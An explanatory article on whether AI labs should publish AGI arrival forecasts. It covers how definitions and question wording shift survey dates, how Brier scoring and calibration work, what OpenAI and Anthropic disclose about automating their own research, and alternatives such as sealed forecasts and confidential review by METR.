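# Should AI Labs Publish Forecasts of When AGI Will Arrive? Disclosure, Track Records and Calibration

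## What an AGI forecast claims and how it is scored

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive or economically valuable work. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, quotes a 1997 definition that describes systems that rival the human brain "in complexity and speed" and can replace human intelligence in almost any industrial or military operation. Several companies now say they intend to build AGI.

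Forecasts of when AGI will arrive, often called timelines, come from AI labs and their leaders, surveys of researchers, expert panels, public forecasting platforms, and quantitative models. Labs and research groups disagree about whether to publish theirs. Some give dates, some announce only short-range goals, and some have stopped publishing forecasts. Whether the public benefits from a published date depends largely on whether anyone can tell a good forecast from a bad one. This is hard because two people who both say "AGI by 2035" may have different events in mind and very different degrees of confidence.

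### Definitions, and the dates that come with them

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". It doesn't specify which work counts, how to test for it or who decides. "Most" could refer to jobs, hours or wages, and AI might pass the halfway mark on each in a different year. The Decoder, a technology news site, relayed a report that OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft added a financial condition to similar wording, requiring the systems to also generate returns of around $100 billion for early investors. OpenAI was losing money at the time and expected no annual profit before 2029, so a system could have met the charter's definition years before meeting that condition.

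Surveys of researchers tend to use a stricter target. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in autumn 2023. It defines high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as achieved when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The charter's definition requires "most" rather than "every", and doesn't require machines to be cheaper. Respondents were told to consider feasibility and ignore adoption.

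The same survey contains the clearest evidence that wording alone changes the forecast date. A smaller group from the same pool of researchers was asked about "full automation of labor", when machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people. An occupation is roughly a bundle of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. Yet the combined forecast gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 and of full automation only by 2116. The peer-reviewed version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* keeps both dates.

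Grace and colleagues say that they do not know what accounts for the gap. They point out that respondents considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers before estimating when full automation would arrive, and thinking about particular jobs may have led them to give later dates. Only respondents to the HLMI question were told to assume that science continues without major disruption. Some respondents may also have considered physical work, or actual adoption, when answering one question but not the other. Any of these could explain the gap without a difference in beliefs about how fast AI is improving.

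Even when the definition is fixed, the format of the question affects the forecast. Grace and colleagues gave half of their respondents years and asked for probabilities, and gave the other half probabilities and asked for years. The 50% point for HLMI was 34 years away in the first group and 17 in the second. The researchers do not claim to know which format is more accurate, so they averaged the two.

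The label HLMI also doesn't guarantee that two surveys asked about the same thing. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which reports a survey from 2019, uses the same initials for "human-level machine intelligence", which it defines as machines that can collectively do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. That is a much lower bar than every task. Specialists also mix up these definitions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research organisation RAND, attaches a third definition (most human professions, done as well as a typical human) to the dates from the Grace survey. It also describes full automation of labor as requiring deployment, a requirement that the survey's instructions ruled out. RAND discloses that language models drafted most of the report's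 text and that people then checked it.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI more carefully. It reports forecasts from a panel of AI experts and superforecasters, who are people selected for their record of accurate scored forecasts. It defines AGI as a commercially available system that can outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. AGI counts as having arrived when more than half of the panel agree that it exists. A footnote words the target differently, as beating *top* human performance on the vast majority of non-physical tasks. The median expert gave an 80% chance of AGI arriving before 2100 and, if it does arrive, a median date of 2050.

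Anyone can enter a prediction on the forecasting platform Metaculus. Its question *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) requires a single system to pass several concrete tests, according to the terms reproduced by Longterm Wiki. These include a two-hour conversation in which judges try hard to expose the system as a machine, and a test of general robotic capabilities. In August 2025, the platform's median forecast was July 2032.

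The 18-year gap between 2032 and 2050 can't be attributed to definitions alone, since different people answered at different times. Sarma and colleagues think definitions contribute, because a platform needs checkable criteria, which are narrower than the broad idea of AGI and therefore easier to meet. But the definitions can't be simply ranked from easy to hard. Metaculus's definition requires robotics, which the panel's leaves out, while the panel's requires a product on sale at a tolerable price.

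If a lab builds a system better and cheaper than people at everything but keeps it in-house, the system counts as HLMI but not as the panel's AGI, which must be a product on sale. Sarma and colleagues handle this by separating three stages: the capability exists, organisations use it, and society measurably changes. In their example, a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 may both be right.

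Some researchers doubt that there is a threshold to forecast, because AI abilities are so uneven. Sarma and colleagues partly agree. A definition that requires *all* tasks stays coherent however uneven the abilities are, but the unevenness makes progress towards it hard to judge. A system ahead of people in 80% of domains might be very close to meeting the definition or very far from it, depending on what is in the other 20%.

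### Distribution, median, most likely year and goal

News reports use "predicts AGI by" for four different things. The most complete is a probability distribution, which divides 100% among all the years in which AGI might arrive and the possibility that it never does. The median is the date by which the forecaster thinks AGI has a 50% chance of arriving. The mode is the single most likely year. A company goal is a date by which a firm intends to finish something, and it may not come with a probability.

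Here is an invented forecast, made at the start of 2027, of a shape that is common for this kind of question.

| Period | Chance of arrival in the period | Chance of arrival by its end |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 8% | 8% |
| 2028 | 16% | 24% |
| 2029 | 12% | 36% |
| 2030 | 9% | 45% |
| 2031 | 7% | 52% |
| 2032–2040 | 25% | 77% |
| After 2040, or never | 23% | |

The forecast's most likely year is 2028 and its median is 2031. Both are accurate summaries of the same opinion, but a headline that says "expert predicts AGI in 2028" leaves out that the expert sees a 76% chance that 2028 will end without AGI. The most likely year comes before the median when a distribution has a long right tail, because the many later years add up to a large share of the probability even though each one is unlikely.

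The tail also makes small movements of a median look more important than they are. In August 2025, the middle half of the distribution on the Metaculus question ran from November 2027 to December 2041. By the end of October, a related question page, posted by Anthony (2020), showed the median at June 2033, eleven months later than before, and the middle half running from October 2028 to June 2045. That shift is modest compared with the October range of more than 16 years, though someone could report it as "AGI slips by a year".

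Conditional medians need even more care. The Forecasting Research Institute's median of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert considers 80% likely. Multiplying 50% by 80% gives about a 40% chance of arrival by 2050. The panel's upper quartile, also conditional, is 2065, which gives a 60% chance by then. The unconditional median is therefore somewhere in the late 2050s. This estimate is rough because medians taken across many people do not multiply exactly, but ignoring the condition still causes a large error of about seven or eight years.

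Forecasts of a vote can also be misread as probabilities. A commenter on *Introducing LEAP*, the post that announced the panel, noticed that the institute had reported answers about three scenarios for 2030 as plain probabilities, when the question was which scenario panelists would later judge the best match. The institute agreed to correct this. The commenter also suspected that the answers were not probabilities, since the question asked what percentage of panelists would choose each scenario. A respondent who expects a scenario to get 30% of the votes should answer 30, even if certain that it will lose.

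Goals are the loosest of the four. In October 2025, a TechCrunch headline quoted OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that the company "will have" a "legitimate AI researcher" by 2028. The headline gives no probability, so a reader scoring it in 2028 would have to guess whether it meant 90% confidence or an ambitious plan that the company expected to miss half the time.

Yet labs need probabilities for their own purposes. In its charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with and start assisting a safety-conscious project that comes close to AGI first. Applying that clause requires a forecast, because its example of a trigger is "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years", or, in the terms used here, a median less than two years away.

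Few well-known people publish full probability distributions for when AGI will arrive. FutureSearch compared researchers who have published two or more precise forecasts with confidence intervals, and observed that most famous people in AI make no specific predictions and that those who do seldom update them.

### Calibration and the Brier score

Once a forecast has a probability, a date and a definition, there are standard ways to grade it. The first is calibration. A forecaster is calibrated if events given an 80% chance happen about 80% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. Calibration describes a whole record, so one event that was given 80% and didn't happen shows very little. About one in five such events should fail to happen.

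The second is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), averaged over all claims. A score of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible.

If a forecaster gives each of ten claims an 80% probability and eight come true, each hit contributes (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 and each miss contributes (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64. The total is 8 × 0.04 + 2 × 0.64 = 1.60, so the average is 0.16. A forecaster who says 50% every time scores (0.5)² = 0.25 on every claim, whatever the outcome, so anyone whose average is above 0.25 would have scored better by doing the same.

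The squaring has a useful effect on honesty. If someone really believes that an event has probability *p* but states *q*, the score they should expect is

(*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

The first term penalizes forecasters for misstating their belief, and it is zero only when *q* equals *p*. The second reflects how uncertain the event is, which the forecaster cannot change. A lab leader who privately thinks a milestone is 60% likely but announces 95% should expect a score of 0.12 + 0.24 = 0.36, well above the 0.25 expected from a forecast of 50%. This penalty deters misstatement only if someone scores the forecasts.

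A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated and still tell us little. If ten of twenty questions turn out yes, a forecaster who says 50% to all twenty is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't help anyone tell which ten. A second forecaster says 90% to ten of the questions, of which nine turn out yes, and 10% to the other ten, of which one does. This forecaster is also perfectly calibrated but separates the likely from the unlikely, and so gets a better Brier score, 0.09 instead of 0.25. The ten claims at 80% have the same weakness as the first forecaster's, to a lesser degree. Anyone who knew that eight in ten such claims come true, and knew nothing about any particular one, would also score 0.16.

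Luck can also distort a short record. A forecaster whose "80%" claims come true only 60% of the time will still get at least eight right in about one of every six sets of ten claims.

### What anyone can score before AGI arrives

Scoring forecasts requires outcomes, which is a problem for AGI forecasting but not for weather forecasting. Sarma and colleagues call it the calibration problem. AGI would be a one-time event and has not happened, so no forecast of its arrival has ever resolved positively. Most older predictions were also informal, with vague targets, and nobody tracked them.

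RAND's second point is that forecasters' performance on questions that have resolved may not carry over to AGI. Someone can be well calibrated on whether an AI system will pass 90% on a named exam by a named year, and badly calibrated on when machines will reach human-level general intelligence. The exam question has a clear answer and a trend to extrapolate, whereas the definition of AGI is disputed and the trend may break over a decade or more. AI researchers know the subject but mostly have no forecasting record, while superforecasters have a record but mostly lack expertise in AI. According to Sarma and colleagues, there is no empirical basis for deciding how to weigh the two groups' forecasts.

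RAND claims that transfer is unproven, which is weaker than claiming there is none. This also seems to weaken good track records more than bad ones as evidence. A good record on one-year questions is weak support for a fifteen-year forecast, but if someone's 90% predictions come true only half the time, that is a fair reason to discount what they say about AGI.

Sarma and colleagues recommend tournaments on intermediate milestones, six to 24 months ahead, with standard wording and systematic tracking of who gets them right. The Forecasting Research Institute has already asked its panel a question of this kind. Experts forecast the longest software task, measured by the time a human expert needs, that the best AI model would complete with 80% success by the end of 2026. The starting point on 20 April was 1.5 hours, and the median expert forecast was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, with the survey still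 open, METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. One such result proves little, but over many questions the outcome should exceed a well-calibrated forecaster's median about half the time, which anyone can check.

However, milestones need benchmarks that stay informative as systems improve. Sarma and colleagues cite MMLU, an exam across 57 subjects on which human experts score around 90%. A leading model scored about 43% in 2020 and another scored 86.4% by 2023, after which the top systems' scores were so close that the exam could barely distinguish them. Some of the gain may also have come from test questions leaking into training data. A forecaster can therefore be right about a benchmark and learn less than expected about AGI. RAND acknowledges that how much weight to give long-range forecasts based on accuracy on milestones is an open problem.

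A forecast can also be scored when a date it covers has passed. Any distribution can be split into yes-or-no questions, one for each year's end. The invented forecaster above gave 24% to AGI by the end of 2028. If AGI has not arrived by then, the score on that question is 0.24², or about 0.06, which is respectable even though 2028 was the forecaster's "most likely year". A rival who had said 90% would score 0.81. Successive years are not independent tests, because the same pace of progress determines the outcome of each. Scoring also requires a definition firm enough for people to agree that the date passed without AGI, and the charter's definition is not firm enough for that.

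These scores are also lopsided. Until AGI arrives, every such question resolves "no", and whoever gave the lowest probability gets the best score. A sceptic who says 1% each year will rank first every year until AGI arrives, and will then score 0.98. Until then, passed dates can identify people who expected AGI too soon but not people who expect it too late.

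## What AI labs publish about timing, and the case for publishing

Nobody can score a lab's AGI forecasts unless the lab publishes them, and so far labs have published little that can be scored. No major lab appears to publish an official forecast that defines AGI and gives a probability for each date. Labs do publish looser statements of belief, executives' personal estimates and target dates for research. In 2026 they also began to publish measurements of how much AI is speeding up their own work.

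### What each lab discloses

Anthropic came close to issuing a company forecast in March 2025, when it told the White House science office that it expected powerful AI systems in late 2026 or early 2027. It gave no probability.

OpenAI's nearest equivalent is a June 2026 post by Altman and Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, covered in The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"*. They give the company's "internal belief" that by March 2028 it "may have a significant fraction of our research being done by AI systems" alongside its own researchers. Nobody could score this claim, because "may" is compatible with any outcome and "a significant fraction" could mean a tenth or a half.

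Executives' personal estimates are hard to separate from company views when they appear on the company's website. Pachocki (2026) wrote *Perplexity and Intelligence* in the first person, and it appears on OpenAI's site. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, he suggests that "as soon as 2027" there could be an avalanche of fundamental advances in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict a vast body of data. "As soon as" gives the early end of a range but not the median, and it's unclear whether OpenAI as an organisation shares the estimate.

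OpenAI's most prominent disclosures are dated research goals. In October 2025, Altman said the company aimed to build an "automated AI research intern" by September 2026 and a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push* quotes him explaining that OpenAI might "totally fail", but that given the potential impacts "we think it is in the public interest to be transparent about this".

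In September 2026, OpenAI announced that by its own measurements it had met the intern goal, and it restated its goal for March 2028. OpenAI has kept that date but changed how it describes the goal. In October the goal was a "true automated AI researcher", and in June it was AI working "in tandem" with staff. In September it was an automated researcher that can work under human supervision, although Fortune (2026) describes a system that could set its own research questions.

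Published indicators do not include a date for AGI. *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (Help Net Security, 2026) summarises several that OpenAI released with its September announcement. In June, AI agents' total effort in OpenAI's research organisation was still below that of people, but by mid-August agents were putting in 3.1 workdays of effort for every eight hours of human labour. The median researcher using coding agents used more than $600 of AI output a day at the prices OpenAI charges outside developers, and researchers at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. OpenAI also sorted the agents' work into six phases of research and found that they rarely did high-level planning.

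Anthropic's R&D Automation Index estimates the share of the company's AI research and development that its Claude models lead. Anthropic put the share at 26% for August 2026, up from under 1% in February, and disclosed that its own models made the ratings.

OpenAI's most technical indicator came in November 2026, when Pachocki published the perplexity of its base models, which are models that have been through pretraining only. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. The model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). If it gave probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂, …, *p*ₙ to the *n* tokens that actually came next, then

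log-perplexity = −(log *p*₁ + log *p*₂ + … + log *p*ₙ) / *n*,

and perplexity is the exponential of that number. Lower is better. HeadTopics' *OpenAIがAIの進化を測る内部指標「パープレキシティ」を公開* gives an intuitive reading: a model that narrows the next token to ten equally likely candidates has a perplexity of 10, and perfect prediction would give 1.

The Free Press Journal lists the abilities that OpenAI saw at successive levels. The middle column below gives each level as a perplexity, assuming OpenAI uses natural logarithms.

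| Log-perplexity | Perplexity | What OpenAI observed |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 2.7 | Fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 (GPT-4) | 2.5 | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| About 0.76 | 2.1 | Answers to long-standing mathematical problems, after an upgrade to the model |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 | Unknown; Pachocki expects further new abilities |

Pachocki stresses that nobody could easily have predicted which abilities would appear at which level of perplexity. Using this curve to predict when AGI will arrive would therefore also require a forecast of the perplexity at which AGI appears, which OpenAI does not offer.

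The curve also misses a lot of progress. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have about the same perplexity, although they are almost three years apart. OpenAI's gains between them came almost entirely from later stages of training and from teaching models to reason at length.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, tried to measure how much the curve leaves out, using models whose weights anyone can download. Among models with the same base perplexity, scores on a broad index of capabilities still rose 52% as fast as they did at the open-weight frontier (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). He isn't sure the result applies to the closed labs.

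Labs' results are hard to compare because the labs use different data and divide text into tokens differently. HeadTopics reports that Microsoft AI responded by measuring its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's test set and got a log-perplexity of 0.819, close to that of the base model for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Mowshowitz called on Anthropic and Google to publish their own figures.

Confidential briefings to governments are the form of disclosure outsiders know least about, since a successful one leaves no public record. Sarma and colleagues name the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation among the bodies that evaluate AI capabilities, but testing a model is different from hearing when its maker expects AGI. What the labs have shared confidentially with METR, which is not a government body, is better documented. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes access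 to the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, along with non-public information such as how the companies use them.

### What labs know that outsiders don't

The most direct argument for publishing is that labs can see things nobody else can. When METR published an assessment of Anthropic in November 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that most research happens inside the frontier labs, so outside observers and policymakers struggle to tell how fast progress is accelerating. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his statement. In its September post, OpenAI similarly argues that the public needs to know how the most capable systems are developing inside the labs, not only about specific risks and incidents.

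METR's findings support them. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR investigated for 11 weeks and saw results for three unreleased models trained between July and October. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast as before on the company's version of a standard capability index (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

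Outsiders had not seen this clearly. Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the assessment led many people to shorten their timelines, and that METR's own team had not expected substantial acceleration. He also quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who argued that the acceleration is visible only when the unreleased models are included.

Mowshowitz thought people shouldn't have been so surprised. Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying for some time that their private information pointed to short timelines, and six weeks earlier Anthropic had published an estimate of at least a 1.5-fold speed-up. If people discounted the labs' statements but changed their minds when an outside group had examined the data, a bare AGI date from a lab would have persuaded few of them, which weakens the case for publishing one.

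Access to the data does not settle what it means for timing either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain. Sarma and colleagues found more broadly that people with similar training who work in the same organisation and look at the same data often disagree greatly about timelines.

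A forecast does have one advantage over data in that it gives away less. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to protect information that could speed up other developers, but METR could still publish its highest-level conclusions about risk. Similarly, a lab could state a 30% chance of AGI within three years without showing competitors how to build it.

But short summaries can mislead. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares two versions of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that its research had sped up, but "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, which METR read, the central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators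 implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Anthropic could have avoided the problem by publishing a range.

### Time to prepare

Governments and workers need time to adjust, which seems to be what Altman had in mind when he cited the potential impacts of an automated researcher. Sarma and colleagues note that some credible forecasters, including leaders of frontier labs, expect AGI within one to four years. If they are right, institutions will have to prepare in far less time, and some preparations may come too late.

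Even so, RAND recommends that governments prepare for a range of futures rather than plan around a date, and that they fix triggers for reassessment in advance. Its examples include AI completing software projects that last several weeks on its own, and AI substantially automating more than 50% of AI research. RAND also says that safety measures should follow what systems can do, help for workers can follow observed job losses and changes in productivity, and investment in innovation should continue whatever anyone believes about timelines.

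Triggers fail when preparation takes longer than the warning they give. Suppose a government needs three years to set up a retraining scheme, and the trigger comes one year before AGI. If it waits for the trigger, the scheme will be ready two years after AGI arrives. If the scheme costs $1 billion and would prevent $10 billion of losses, starting early is worthwhile as long as the chance of AGI within the planning period is above 10%.

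So an early start requires a forecast, but a median date is the wrong kind. Two labs could both give 2040 as their median while one puts the chance of AGI within five years at 2% and the other at 20%. The government in the example should act on a 20% chance but not on a 2% chance. A probability for each of the next few years would be more useful to it than the year in which the odds reach 50%.

Sarma and colleagues add that even a probability doesn't show decision-makers whether their own actions would change it. They recommend conditional forecasts, such as how timelines would shift under different levels of investment or different diplomatic scenarios. A lab is well placed to make some of these. For instance, it could estimate, without defining AGI, how much longer its automated researcher would take to build with half the planned computing power.

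### Claims that others can check

A public date also gives outsiders something to hold a lab to, though its value depends heavily on who checks whether the lab met it. On OpenAI's intern goal, Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an 'Automated Research Intern'* (2026) objects that OpenAI set the goal, wrote the definition, took the measurements and published the assessment. The definition covers well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Gear Live adds that most of the evidence concerns spending. Agent-workdays and the cost of AI output measure how much work OpenAI gives its agents, and both could rise steeply even if much of the output were useless.

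Internal surveys have similar problems. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, which relied partly on a survey of how staff used the company's model. METR concluded that the survey was little help in judging the overall level of risk because of its sample size, framing and coarse questions. METR's earlier research had also shown that it is hard to get calibrated answers to such surveys.

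These are reasons to have someone outside the lab write the test and judge the result. They are also reasons to forecast short-range milestones rather than AGI dates, because the people who made the forecast will still be around to answer for the result. Scoring a goal like OpenAI's properly would require a probability, which "we may totally fail" doesn't give. A later section covers how often labs' dated claims have come true.

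### Rumour, and rules for every lab

When labs don't publish information, people have to guess at it. Mowshowitz quotes Nathan Calvin, who strongly suspected that METR's unredacted assessment contained perplexity scores for Anthropic's models, but said he had no private information. He may be right, but other readers can't tell. Calvin was guessing about a measurement, so an AGI date from Anthropic wouldn't have helped. Publishing the measurement, or explaining why it wasn't published, would have settled the question.

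One lab's disclosure can also put pressure on others. When OpenAI released its perplexity figures, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo thanked the company and said it had shared more than Anthropic had. Ajeya Cotra of METR hoped other companies would follow. But the lab that discloses first also helps its competitors. Pachocki acknowledges that the figures give them a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, and argues that the urgency of shared safety measures outweighs this.

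A disclosure rule for every lab would spread the burden. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI wants AI companies to be required to disclose their progress towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps develop better AI, which then contributes to further advances. Sarma and colleagues describe the same difficulty as a collective action problem. They consider the automation of AI research the most relevant leading indicator of rapid gains in capability and think labs are best placed to track it. They recommend that labs start now, using standard formats that would allow wider sharing later. Voluntary commitments or government-brokered agreements could then set a common minimum. If labs don't do this, outsiders will have to infer the level of automation from indirect signals, which Sarma and colleagues expect to be far less reliable.

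Neither proposal involves an AGI date. A practical reason to leave it out is that an inspector can't check whether a stated probability is what the company's leaders believe in the way they can check a lab's count of agent-workdays against its computer logs.

RAND also recommends that forecasting institutions be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict. Together with its advice on monitoring, this suggests that labs should supply measurements in a common format and outsiders should turn them into forecasts. A lab's forecast of its own success also advertises the lab to investors and recruits, so readers have reason to discount it even when it is sincere. The main weakness of this arrangement is that independent forecasters can only use what the labs let them see.

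### Alternatives to a public date

A lab that doesn't want to announce a date could seal its forecast. It would write down a definition of AGI and a probability for each year, add a long random string so that nobody could guess the contents, and publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the file. Any change to the file would change the fingerprint, so the lab couldn't alter the forecast later without being caught. An outside body would keep a copy and open it on a fixed date, because a lab with the only copy could reveal its accurate forecasts and withhold the inaccurate ones. This would build a track record without affecting competitors or markets before that date, but it wouldn't help anyone who needs to prepare sooner.

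With confidential filing, at least one outsider gets the information immediately. Anthropic's arrangement with METR shows how this can work. Anthropic gave METR a private version of its risk report and extensive internal data, but kept the right to redact non-public information from what METR published. METR could still disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on it.

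Under these terms, METR was able to disagree publicly with Anthropic in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR accepted that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A lab could file its AGI forecast in the same way with a government body or a group like METR, which could tell the public whether the lab's statements matched the forecast. The main drawback, which McCandlish accepts, is that heavy redaction makes it harder for others to check the reviewer's work.

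A third party could also question a lab's staff directly. METR did some of this at Anthropic, through interviews and informal Slack polls. The Indian Express reports that users of the most capable internal model said they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. The lab's models, however, were improving at only about twice their earlier rate. These figures could both be accurate, because experiments still have to wait for computing power, so faster individual work doesn't speed up the whole lab by the same amount. It would therefore be misleading to treat staff's estimates of their own productivity as a forecast.

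A better survey would ask about events that will resolve within a year or so. The third party would choose the sample, keep the answers anonymous and publish the whole spread. If coworkers with the same data disagree as much as Sarma and colleagues found, the spread is more informative than a single official forecast. Anonymity would let staff give dates their employer might not like. After a few rounds, the third party would know whose short-range forecasts had been accurate.

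Finally, labs could update their forecasts on a fixed schedule, such as every quarter, answering the same questions with the same wording each time. This would keep them from publishing only when the news suits them. The interval would have to be short. Sarma and colleagues warn that annual assessments will be too slow if transformative capabilities emerge in the late 2020s.

Forecasts published on a schedule would have made it easier to interpret the change to OpenAI's goal for March 2028. When the company softened its language in June 2026, The Decoder couldn't tell whether the reasons were technical or social. OpenAI could have published two probabilities each quarter: that it would meet the goal *as first worded*, and that it could meet it if it still wanted to. A technical setback would have lowered both, while a change of mind about full automation would have lowered only the first.

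## Why organisations stop publishing AGI dates

No major lab or forecasting group appears to have formally announced that it would stop publishing AGI dates. Usually, a researcher declines to name a year, staff advise one another not to discuss timelines, or a company replaces "AGI" with another term and gives no date for that either. Some people have explained their silence publicly, but others' reasons are known only second-hand. Legal and commercial explanations are mostly guesses about incentives.

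People can keep citing a forecast after the forecaster stops publishing new ones. In 2011, Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, gave AGI a 10% chance of arriving by 2018 and a 50% chance by 2028. In a 2019 online discussion, a participant still cited 2028 as Legg's view but couldn't find a recent statement of it. Even with no news about AI, the 50% should have changed by then, because once 2018 had passed without AGI, the original forecast implied a chance of (50 − 10) / (100 − 10), or about 44%, by 2028.

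### Doubts that anyone can know the year

Eliezer Yudkowsky has given the best-known argument against naming dates. He co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI. In 2016 he wrote that if someone asked him for a specific year, he would say that he didn't know and that nobody else had good knowledge either.

Yudkowsky's October 2017 essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* argues that important technologies have often seemed decades away to the public, and even to leading scientists, five years before they arrived. Enrico Fermi, for example, thought net energy from nuclear power was 50 years off, two years before he oversaw the first reactor. Experts also said "fifty years" when AGI really was far away, so Yudkowsky argues that hearing this estimate doesn't tell us whether AGI is close or distant.

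He adds that breakthroughs leave forecasters about as uncertain as before, because nobody knows how many more AGI needs. Someone may be able to predict the timing correctly, but the public can't tell that person apart from the enthusiasts and sceptics.

The argument is much stronger against outsiders than against labs. Yudkowsky was criticising forecasts by people who don't see the leading project's progress reports, whereas labs see at least their own. He also allowed that confident predictions might sometimes be possible one or two years ahead. A lab could accept everything in the essay and still publish its estimate of the chance that it will build AGI within two years. But without a track record, it couldn't easily show the public why its forecast deserves more trust than anyone else's.

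Someone who is unsure of the year can still give a range. In the same 2016 remarks, Yudkowsky said that he seemed to be planning for a horizon of between eight and 40 years. Around 2017, MIRI gave its supporters a vague forecast. It said that its staff disagreed about timelines but collectively assigned a medium-to-high probability to AGI not arriving by, for example, 2035. It added that research staff now thought AGI before 2035 was moderately more likely than they had a year or two earlier.

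Yudkowsky made a different objection in a December 2021 reply to Bio Anchors, Ajeya Cotra's forecast of when there will be enough computing power for transformative AI. He argued that naming particular years is bad for people's thinking. He avoided turning his own intuitions into probabilities because he worried that the numbers would be less sensible than the intuitions. But he conceded that his behaviour seemed to imply a median AGI date well before 2050.

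That concession weakens the objection. Someone who chooses projects as though AGI will probably arrive before 2050 is already acting on a forecast, whether or not they write it down. Writing it down may distort it, but otherwise nobody, including the forecaster, can check later how accurate it was. Yudkowsky has at least published his reasoning at length, unlike many others who keep quiet about dates.

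### Fear of speeding up AI

Some organisations worried that the forecasts themselves were dangerous. If a respected group says AGI is near, investors may put more money into building it and rival developers may hurry. The forecast would then be reflexive, meaning that publishing it changes the chance of the event it predicts.

The evidence that organisations acted on this worry is second-hand. In the 2019 discussion, Ben Pace, who works on the forum LessWrong, wrote that many well-informed people explicitly recommended not sharing information about timelines. He said he was thinking of OpenAI, MIRI, Open Philanthropy (a large funder of AI safety work) and the Future of Humanity Institute (then a research centre at Oxford), but he didn't name the people or quote their reasons. Miles Brundage, a policy researcher then at OpenAI, recalled in 2022 that five years earlier many people in the effective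 altruism community had been sceptical of discussing short timelines in public, because they feared accelerating progress or competition. Neither account shows that any of these organisations had a formal policy.

Pace accepted that some information should stay secret, but he objected to combining secrecy with alarm. People could see that the field's leaders were frightened and changed their own plans in response, but they couldn't examine the reasons for the fear. He compared them to passengers whose train has been cancelled. A few can see the board with the new platform, and everyone else follows them. Following is often sensible for each passenger, but fifty people walking the same way may be relying on only two or three people's reading of the board.

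An information cascade occurs when people adopt a view because others hold it. Suppose ten researchers each say that AGI will probably arrive within ten years. If each has studied the question separately, their agreement is substantial evidence. If nine have adopted the tenth's forecast on trust, a listener has only one independent opinion but may count ten. Published reasoning can help listeners distinguish these cases, but dates alone can't, because nine copied dates look much like nine independent ones.

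The discussion itself contained an example of rumour filling the gap. It began when someone asked whether MIRI's leaders had very short timelines and high confidence in them. When others replied with public statements by MIRI and Yudkowsky, the questioner said these didn't sound like what they had heard privately. A participant then admitted half-believing, for about two years, a rumour that MIRI had become scared after Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, talked about short timelines at a conference. Another participant had already called the idea of MIRI deferring to Amodei on timelines "not even remotely reasonable".

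Pace also thought companies such as DeepMind had a natural incentive to obscure their progress, so that they alone could judge what was about to happen. He mentioned that visitors to DeepMind's offices had to sign nondisclosure agreements and that employees needed permission to publish blog posts about AI. He guessed that this incentive explained much of the secrecy, but said he wasn't sure.

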